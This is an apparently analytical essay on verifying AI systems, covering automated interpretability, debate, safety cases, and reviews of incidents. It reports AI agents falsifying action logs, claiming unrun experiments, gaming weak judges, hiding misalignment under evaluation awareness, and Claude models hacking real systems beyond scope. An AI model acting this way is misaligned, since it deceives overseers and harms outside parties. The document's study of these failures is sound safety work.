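AI also produces much of what needs checking. It now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In September 2026 the company announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" means that Claude does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and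 supervise, according to 杨's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. The share was below 1% in February. By August about 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at once, though none of the work it measured was fully autonomous. The company analysed over a billion of the agents' decisions from that month and found that an automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total, which is too many for a few people to investigate properly.

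Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that auditing models for alignment was "starting to get really hard", VandeHei and Allen report. He wants new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. But interpretability needs far more labour than people can supply, so researchers have been automating it.

### Scoring an AI's description of a neuron

OpenAI published the best-known method in 2023. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes it, GPT-4 read five text excerpts that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then received only the description and some new text, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

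*Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a neuron that GPT-4 described as responding to citations. Suppose its actual activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 6 and 8, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 8 and 6. The correlation is 0.92, because the simulator correctly predicted which tokens the neuron would fire on and was only slightly wrong about how strongly.

OpenAI ran this on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more. At a score of 0.8, the predictions account for only 64% of the variation (0.8²). Like Goodfire's tests, the score covers only the kind of text the researchers used.

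A high score doesn't establish that the neuron affects the model's output in the way its description suggests. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked this by intervening on neurons. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no effect of the kind described. Goodfire's recent descriptions are much better, partly because its agents experiment on the neurons.

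Another weakness is that GPT-4 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions. As with the two halves of a natural-language autoencoder, a misunderstanding shared by both steps wouldn't lower the score, so *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) recommends using a different model for each.

Newer systems work more like researchers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of a circuit and asked it to work out what each part does. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In each round, Claude proposed three to five hypotheses and chose experiments to test them, such as replacing a part's activations with those from a different sentence. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per part, including experiments. GPT-5 then compared Claude's conclusions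 with those human experts had published for six such circuits.

Claude's conclusions often agreed with the experts'. But Haklay and colleagues found that Claude could recite the published account of the Mary and John circuit from memory, down to the numbers of individual attention heads, though it never mentioned this while it worked. GPT-5 remembered the account too. To test whether Claude was using its experiments at all, the researchers mixed random noise into the results. Accuracy fell substantially only when noise made up more than 70% of the results, so Claude did depend on the evidence, but its memory may have helped.

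The experts weren't always right either. They had labelled one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in 150 passages of ordinary text it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a test that needs no expert. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's behaviour. By this test, Claude's groupings of heads were better than random ones but, on average, worse than the experts'. This check is sounder because its result depends on the network instead of on another model's assessment of it.

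A person who reads only an agent's summary could miss much cruder errors. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run experiments when their code showed they had not.

### When checking is easier than producing

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is optimistic about delegation for a general reason, which is that people often find it easier to check work than to produce it. His *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* argues that this is true of academic research, including alignment research. If he is right, people could supervise AI researchers who are better at research than they are.

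Some problems have answers that are easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can check in a minute that 83 × 97 is right. The same is true of machine-checked proofs.

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that people tend to think of problems chosen because their answers are easy to check. It gives a counterexample from computing. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello" and ends, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

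One good reply is that a customer who can't tell whether a program stops can reject it and ask for a simpler one. Safety inspectors could similarly refuse any AI design that comes without evidence they can check. They would have to give up designs that are safe but hard to assess, and if they kept rejecting designs until one passed, that one could still be unsafe. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones. About 11 of 1,000 attempts will pass, and ten of those will be wrong. On harder problems, where fewer attempts are right, an even larger share of the accepted answers is likely to be wrong.

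A person can more easily check an AI assistant's claim that a model has a flaw than its claim that the model has none. If the assistant catches the model lying, it can quote the line, and the person can read it in context. But if it reports no lies in a million pages, the person must either trust the search or repeat it. Judgements about a model's motives, or about its effects over ten years, are even harder to check because people may disagree about what would count as evidence.

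In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed training methods that reduced ten common alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, while preserving the models' capabilities. The agents' methods did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and the best one also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Anthropic could score every attempt on a benchmark, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well agents would do on problems that have no good benchmark.

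In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that AI systems doing alignment research could produce a convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessment even if none of them was trying to deceive anyone, because much of the research consists of "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful, and proposes starting with work that people can evaluate well, then using the results to help automate the more conceptual work. This plan depends on the first kind of work being useful for checking the second, which nobody has yet established.

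### Letting two AIs argue

Debate is meant to make fuzzy claims easier to check. Two AI models argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. If one debater makes a long argument with a single false step, the other has a reason to point it out, so the judge doesn't have to find it. If no flaw is found, that is stronger evidence that the argument is sound, because a capable opponent was looking for one.

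Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether AI debate helps people judge claims about scientific and technological topics that few people know well. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Guessing would have scored 50%, so most of the gain came from undoing the judges' false beliefs. With a weighted vote among several human judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead of two AIs debating, accuracy didn't improve.

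AI judges benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which may have been chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help.

Rhetorical tricks can also sway judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. When one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The study included only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one AI judge, so tricks that weren't screened this way would probably have less effect. But an AI trained to win debates would also keep whichever tricks worked.

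In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model to judge the solutions without seeing the right answers. When the solver trained alone, it learned to persuade the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who attacked the solution. The judge voted eight times on each problem. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so each could gain only if the other lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer than without the critic, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the right answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

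Early versions without a word limit failed because the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but stopped the critic from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably teaches the players to exploit the judge unless designers restrict them.

A judge who already has a solution to assess may need only one good critique. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In three pairs, a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the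 judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critic.

How well other forms of assistance work also seems to depend on who is judging. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this helped the weakest judges by 6.3% on average but made stronger judges slightly worse.

All these experiments use questions with known answers, because otherwise researchers couldn't tell whether the judge was right. Leike says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers are still working "on easy mode", since current models aren't really superhuman. No one has yet tested whether a critic can let people check a superhuman system's plans.

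### Thompson's compiler

If people don't understand the AI they are judging, they probably don't understand the AI that helps them judge it. They could ask a third AI to check the second, but then they need a reason to trust the third.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a similar problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into instructions for the machine. Thompson explained how to alter a compiler so that it secretly added a password known to him whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source code. Every later compiler built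 with the altered one would still add the password to the login program, although nobody could discover this by reading the source code.

Thompson concluded that reading a program's source code can't protect people who build the program with untrusted tools. At an AI company, a model might write the code that trains its successor, run the safety tests and summarise the results. A manager who read only the summary would be in the same position as a programmer reading Thompson's clean source code. An AI assistant can also mislead people even if nobody has tampered with it, because its training left it with a blind spot.

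A weaker model could be a more trustworthy assistant if it can't carry out a complicated deception, or if people have used it for years. But an honest model may still not be competent enough to help. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment had no hidden aims, and the solver still learned to fool it. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a weak judge can make good use of a stronger critic, but only if it checks the critic's claims. Someone also has to establish that the weaker model is trustworthy, which is easier mainly because it can do less harm.

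Others would rely on independent assistants. The computer scientist David Wheeler worked out a defence of this kind against Thompson's attack. He compiled the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then used the result to compile the same code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final product should match it bit for bit. The unrelated compiler can have flaws, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick.

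Language models' reports can't be compared so neatly, because two honest assistants will write different reports about the same evidence, and someone has to decide which differences matter. Independent reports are also hard to get. Claude and GPT-5 come from rival companies, but both had memorised the same published circuit, so their agreement about it was weaker evidence than it appeared.

Spot checks by people end the regress, at least for the items they check. If people check 300 randomly chosen conclusions and find no errors, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. This works only if a person can check each conclusion separately. To find things the assistant left out, people also have to sample the original evidence.

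### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in tested several of these ideas. Three researchers wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, trying to establish what the agents had done and why.

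They had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Many of these records ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, they would contain about a billion words. Reading them at 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would take 22 years.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large teams of other agents. The work used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. The agents searched for patterns, classified messages, and selected a small number of passages for people to read. They also wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis.

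Some of that analysis was wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of records. The investigators tried to spot-check the work, but the messages, the reasoning and the agents' reports were all hard to interpret without a lot of context. METR writes that it "had to defer to these agents to a substantial extent in practice".

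Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had written an innocent-sounding description of a malicious change to someone else's code, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent of the same kind to review the case, it made the error worse. It suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

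METR couldn't rule out deliberate deception either. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on Sol. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

The evidence also had problems. At least 96 of the agents' records contained falsified actions, showing a different command from the one the agent had run. All the falsifications METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out more skilful ones. The Sol agents searching for falsified records missed some, including the record of the agent that started the message board.

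One check worked better because it started from the raw evidence and didn't require the investigators to trust Sol's selection of what was interesting. They took 100 messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The investigators also couldn't question or run experiments on the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. That excluded similar behaviour during training since May, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the question of how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed 30 direct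 quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in METR's private version.

METR says it knows of no other important omissions, and it praises OpenAI for inviting the investigators back and giving them more data when they found gaps. A commenter on the forum LessWrong was less impressed by *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash.

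Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that the words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's 91 pages. The investigators relied on what the agents had written, some of which the agents had tried to falsify. Henry makes a fair point that activations would have been harder for the agents to edit, but he admits that the tools for reading activations are new and that his own can detect concepts but not intentions. With records this long, people would also have needed AI to read the activations for them.

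Some of METR's conclusions depend on Sol more than others. There is good evidence that agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their task, because people could read the agents' own words. It is much less certain that no agent had falsified its record on a large scale, because that conclusion depends on Sol having searched well. METR is less confident in its account than it would be for a simpler incident, but says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

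### Epistemic debt

Spot checks depend on people who can still recognise a mistake, and reliance on AI may leave fewer such people. Programmers have begun to call this problem epistemic debt, which *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) defines as the widening gap between a system's complexity and its developer's understanding of it. It differs from ordinary technical debt, which is messy code that someone will have to clean up later, because the owner of a program may understand it poorly even when its code is tidy.

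*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) attributes the problem partly to speed, since AI can write code faster than developers can read it. A team may lose track of how its program works and why it was built that way. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) collects programmers' accounts. One developer who had accepted AI-written features without reviewing them describes "getting lost in [their] own projects with no firm mental model".

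According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), experiments have found that people who write with AI remember and understand less of the result. But for professional programmers, much of the evidence consists of personal accounts, and no study has traced which habits prevent the loss outside the classroom. People who audit AI models might be affected less because their job is to look for mistakes, although some of Elasky and colleagues' AI judges, which had the same task, checked less once a critic was there to help.

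People may also not notice what they are losing. *Epistemological Debt* (2026) cites a study in which experienced developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The study measured speed, not understanding, but it is a reason not to rely on auditors' impressions of how well they are keeping up.

Asking the AI for a clearer explanation may not help, because a plausible explanation may not give the reader a lasting understanding. The Oxford AIGI's *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) proposes a better standard, using the example of a family doctor who receives a medical model's prediction. The explanation is good if it helps the doctor see when the model is wrong. Companies could apply the same standard to the people who supervise their AI. They could put known errors into some of the AI's summaries and count how many the reviewers catch. They could also have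 reviewers judge a random sample of the original records before seeing the AI's interpretation.

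## From partial understanding to a decision on release

Whoever decides whether to release a model usually relies on summaries of tests, audits and proofs that other people or AI models carried out. In industries such as nuclear power, engineers organize such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with one claim, for example that a coding assistant won't cause more than $10 million of damage this year. The engineers split this into smaller claims until each rests on something a reviewer can check. Reviewers then look for defeaters, reasons a claim might be false even if the evidence for it is genuine.

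Researchers distinguish three kinds of argument that an AI model is safe. An inability argument is that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried, a control argument is that safeguards would stop it, and an alignment argument is that it wouldn't try. Capability tests can support an inability argument, and engineers can study safeguards without studying the model. An alignment argument requires much more understanding of the model, because someone has to predict what it would do in situations nobody has tried.

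### When nobody understands the safety case

The UK's nuclear regulator judges safety cases against a set of published principles. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) generalises one of them to all critical systems: decision-makers should understand the relevant risks well enough to make a valid decision and accept responsibility for it. He argues that safety cases exist to demonstrate and communicate this understanding.

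A good safety case used to be decent evidence that its author understood the system, because it was so hard to write one without that understanding. Bloomfield, a specialist in safety assurance at City St George's, University of London, worries that this is no longer true. Companies are under pressure to move quickly, and AI can now produce a long, consistent document with claims and evidence wherever a reader expects them. A manager can approve it even if nobody, including the manager, could defend it. The manager may not realize this, because people tend to think they understand something complicated until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

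Bloomfield has a stake in the remedy, since he helped create Assurance 2.0, the method for writing safety cases that he wants to extend. But his diagnosis fits the case of the AI-written model of Etcd, which passed every check even though it had little to do with Etcd's code.

Bloomfield uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of understanding to explain what such a document lacks. For Elgin, someone who understands a topic can use what they know to reason, explain and act, not just recite it. Their beliefs about it support one another, rest on evidence, and stay open to revision. On this view, a consistent story without evidence is a delusion, and test results that nobody has organised don't provide understanding either.

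Elgin also holds that understanding often depends on statements that are false but "true enough". A metro map, for example, straightens the lines and evens out the distances between stations, which helps a passenger change trains but would mislead someone planning to walk. Safety engineers routinely use such simplifications. The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent, which is true enough for 3,000 invoices but badly wrong for a thousand agents that share a message board. A decision-maker therefore has to know which falsehoods a safety case contains and whether they are harmless for the decision at hand.

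### Four things to understand, five ways to show it

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) turns these ideas into a procedure with two documents. The Understanding Basis is a safety case with extra analysis of its simplifications, its links to evidence and its consistency with knowledge from other fields. In the Personal Understanding Statement, the person who has to decide claims to understand the Basis well enough to make the decision, and gives evidence for that claim.

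The decision-maker has to understand four things, which Barrett and colleagues illustrate with a fictional company called RobotCorp. Its robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories, and its chief executive wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code.

| Object of understanding | The question it answers | At RobotCorp |
|---|---|---|
| Safety justification | Why should anyone believe the system is safe enough? | Code checks and physical limits on the robots would prevent injuries |
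| System in context | What will the company deploy, and what surrounds it? | The agent, its permissions, the checks on its code and the robots that run it |
| Decision in its frame | What is the decision for, and what follows if it is wrong? | Cheaper, faster software, at some risk to people near the robots |
| Choice of frame | Why this decision and not another? | A coding agent instead of outsourcing, training or better programming tools |

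If the choice of frame is wrong, the other three don't help much, because a person can understand perfectly why a coding agent is safe enough and still overlook a cheaper option without the agent's remaining risk.

For each object, the decision-maker shows that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. Barrett and colleagues designed tests of these abilities that are hard to bluff. To show they can explain the system, the decision-maker describes it to a colleague without notes and takes 15 minutes of questions. Citing the safety case doesn't count as an answer. For reasoning, they work out how bad code could hurt someone without looking at the safety case. For prediction, an expert secretly prepares changes, such as halving the number of reviewers, and the decision-maker has to say which claims each one would weaken. For challenge, the expert plants two or three errors in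 a plausible analysis, and the decision-maker has to find them without being told how many there are. For revision, the decision-maker learns that a key measurement was unreliable and works out the smallest change that would repair the argument.

Nobody can do all of this for every part of a large system. The method therefore lets a decision-maker rely on someone else's understanding of a part, provided the decision-maker knows that part's role in the argument and can justify the trust. At a company, this could form a long chain in which the chief executive trusts the chief technology officer, who trusts the head of research, who trusts the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues do not settle what would justify trust along the whole chain.

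The last piece is a register of what the decision-maker doesn't understand. Each entry records how well they grasp an item and, separately, whether the decision depends on it. These four come from the RobotCorp exercise:

| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internal architecture of the AI model | Its role only | No, only its results matter | Record it and do nothing |
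| How well the code checks perform | Its role only | Yes | Find out, justify relying on someone else, or don't decide |
| Misbehaviour by a coding agent that nobody has listed | Partial | Yes | Rely on limits that hold whatever the misbehaviour is |
| Whether faulty code in robots already sold could be found and recalled | Partial | Not yet, but it will at deployment | Leave it open for now |

According to the first row, a buyer needs to know almost nothing about a model's insides. The team member who wrote the row added "IIUC" ("if I understand correctly").

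### RobotCorp's coding agent

RobotCorp first planned to use an agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 throughout the company. Google DeepMind had already argued in a published safety case that this model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by secretly pursuing aims its owner doesn't share. The four people playing RobotCorp's staff tried to build on that safety case.

RobotCorp couldn't rely on Google DeepMind's argument to justify a release. The argument applied to use inside Google and assumed Google's own oversight, which customers don't get with the model. The reviewers also took "severe harm" to mean more than $1 billion in damage, 100 times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million, and RobotCorp could not accept even one death.

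The team then examined whether four simplifications in Google DeepMind's argument were true enough. These included the assumptions that oversight designed for human employees works equally well on AI and that AI stealth resembles human stealth. The team judged that none of the four were true enough. It recorded three as defeaters and dropped the fourth from the argument because an AI can write code much faster than people can review it.

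So RobotCorp's team wrote a control argument of its own, with a chance of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months as its top claim. They divided this allowance between kinds of harm:

1/10,000 = 1/20,000 (human malice) + 1/40,000 (honest mistakes by the agent) + 1/40,000 (scheming).

The sum is valid if each possible accident belongs to exactly one branch. But the draft allows the whole 1 in 40,000 for sabotage through the robots' code, which leaves nothing for an agent that attacks the company's own systems. Barrett and colleagues say they haven't yet divided the figure between the two. They also record, as an open defeater, that nobody derived the 1 in 10,000 from anything.

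Testing alone couldn't establish such a figure. By the 3/n rule, RobotCorp would need 30,000 harmless three-month deployments, which would take 7,500 years if run one after another. Even that wouldn't be enough, because the claim covers injuries over the robots' whole life, and a fault introduced in March could hurt someone years later.

The team relied instead on layers of protection. Code can enter the product only if it matches an approved request and passes several different checking tools that the agent can't modify. Another program looks for sabotage spread over many small changes. Two people review safety-relevant code, at first without seeing the agent's explanation, in case it is persuasive but wrong. If bad code still gets through, limits on the robot that no software can override are meant to prevent injury.

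Suppose the agent makes one attempt at sabotage, the checks miss 1 attempt in 200, and the physical limits fail 1 time in 200. If the two failures are independent, the chance of harm is 1 in 40,000, exactly the allowance. With 100 attempts, the chance rises to about 1 in 400. If the agent had helped write the checking tools, they might all miss the same thing, and the team recorded that as a defeater too.

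This is why the register can give the model's architecture so little weight. The team assumed an adversary that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the whole codebase and has read the review process in full. If the safeguards hold against such an adversary, nobody has to know what Gemini 2.5 is really trying to do. I think this argument is right within limits. It is strongest for the physical limits, which engineers can understand as thoroughly as a differential. It is weaker for the code checks, because their success rate would be measured with planted sabotage and so would have the same uncertainty as any audit of planted flaws.

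In the end the team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering evidence about them. Barrett and colleagues count this as the main success of the method. It is a sensible result, though an ordinary sceptical engineer might have reached it too.

They acknowledge that the trial left out a lot. A team of four worked for 12 weeks, with help from a research lead and from Bloomfield, who devised the method. Most of the evidence about RobotCorp's controls doesn't exist, so they couldn't assess its strength. Each person wrote a statement about only one of the four objects, whereas a real decision-maker would need all four. Nobody took the tests of understanding. The trial therefore shows that people can fill in the forms and that doing so reveals problems. It is unknown whether people who pass the tests make better decisions than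 people who fail them.

### Arguments from the training process

Some alignment researchers would look for confidence in something other than detailed explanations of a trained network, because they expect those explanations to favour whatever is easiest to find. A network contains a few strong connections that people can interpret and many weak ones that also contribute to its performance. An inspector who understands the strong connections can report any harm visible there, but can't say whether the weak ones are safe.

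On this view, developers should begin, before training, by arguing why a particular training process would produce a system that behaves well. They could test the argument on toy problems first. Researchers would then need much less interpretability work, because they would only have to check the details the argument depends on.

For example, a developer might argue that a model's chain of thought will stay honest because no grader sees it, so training never rewards the model for making it look good. To check this, reviewers would need to confirm that the graders didn't see the chain of thought, and perhaps look for signs that the model represents its grader while it reasons. They wouldn't need to explain billions of weights.

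The example also shows that an argument from training is only as reliable as the developer's record of what happened in training. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several lapses in Anthropic's training, including exposing the chain of thought to pressure from grading and training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues partly from how its models were trained. One of the main claims in its section on misalignment is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this claim on experience with earlier Claude models, experiments with deliberately bad training processes, the specific training that the models being assessed received, and an audit of the finished models. The training process alone leads Anthropic to conclude only that such misalignment is "somewhat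 unlikely".

Four modest arguments support a conclusion more strongly when they don't share a weakness. Suppose someone starts at even odds that a model is sound, and each argument is three times as likely to look good for a sound model as for a flawed one. If all four look good and are independent, the odds rise to 81 to 1 and the chance of a flaw falls to 1.2%. If they share one weakness and amount to a single piece of evidence, the odds are 3 to 1 and the chance of a flaw is 25%. Anthropic's four arguments are somewhere in between. For instance, experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the audits of those models were good, and the audit of the new models uses similar methods, so a flaw in those methods could weaken both arguments.

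An incident involving Claude Mythos 5 provides direct evidence of how well developers can currently reason from training to behaviour. After the model published harmful code on PyPI, Anthropic searched its models and training data for the cause of the model's faulty reasoning. It had complete access and knew what it was looking for, yet it found no single root cause. The fault appeared in training runs but didn't become more common during training. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the fault. A company that can't explain a known fault from its training records will probably struggle to rule out unknown ones in advance, though this might be easier if the training process were designed to support such an argument.

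### From 0% to 8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic used interpretability in this narrow way in its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, as part of a release decision. A safety case could have cited the model's 0% rate of misaligned behaviour as its strongest evidence, but the model's ability to recognise tests cast doubt on that evidence. When researchers suppressed the model's evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%, which gave an idea of how much that ability mattered.

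In Barrett and colleagues' terms, this is a test of predicting how much else changes if one assumption in the argument fails. The researchers could answer that without explaining how the model produces its behaviour. Neither figure estimates the rate in ordinary use, but anyone who relied on the 0% alone would have been too confident. Anthropic released the model and published the finding.

A year later, the same question was harder to answer from what Anthropic published. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a second model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the audited model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. In all, 43% of transcripts scored that high, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema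 (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, since readers of the Sonnet 4.5 audit could at least see how much the main result might change.

### Anthropic revises an explanation

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The company described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Someone had misconfigured the exercises, which let the models reach the internet. The models kept writing that everything was simulated and appeared to believe it.

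Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew part of that account. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards calling the internet a simulation, and that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

The new explanation for Mythos 5 rests on several experiments, and the ones that changed the evidence in front of the model are the most persuasive:

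- Separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its commands one at a time, without the rest of the incident. They judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time.
- Researchers reran the model from the moment before it committed to uploading the harmful code. Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of runs in which it admitted this possibility from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead in about 45% of runs either way.
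- When they added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never took the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload the code.
- A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before the action, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three more turns in between.

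Interpretability played a minor part. Readings of the activations "weakly suggested" that the model's writing was sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic says it still puts the most trust in the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience with them. That ranking is odd for this incident, because the chain of thought misled the company in July.

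Each explanation leads to a different decision. If the incidents were operational failures, isolating the exercises from the internet would be enough. If the model tends to explain away evidence that it is doing harm, isolation is still necessary, but someone also has to ask whether the model is fit for work where it can't be isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test by UK AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. A misconfiguration can't account for those actions, because UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on.

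Anthropic's audit before release had not given any sign of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a hacking exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope and contained conflicting evidence about whether it was real. It has since added one, and has also tested newer models in a simulated copy of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action there about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The latter two did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so the 30% is hard to interpret.

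The safeguards mostly did better. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads the chain of thought afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the situation as not real.

Anthropic was investigating its own product. It earns money by releasing models, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had filed to go public by late October. That is a reason to discount its statement that the incidents don't represent a new kind of misalignment. It also campaigns for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI and cites the difficulty of such assessments to support this. But it published the transcript of its worst incident and corrected its more flattering July account, which makes the correction easier to believe than the original. Involving an outside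 investigator, METR, also helped. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for incidents, and the search missed some of the transcripts with internet access. The company noticed this in August while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth incident among the missed transcripts.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic called the risk from misalignment low for the models it had in mid-July.

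METR reviewed that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess is that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

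METR accepted an inability argument but found the control and alignment arguments inadequate. An inability argument gets weaker as models become more capable, and Barrett and colleagues expect that such arguments will soon fail for the most capable systems, if they haven't already. METR's companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

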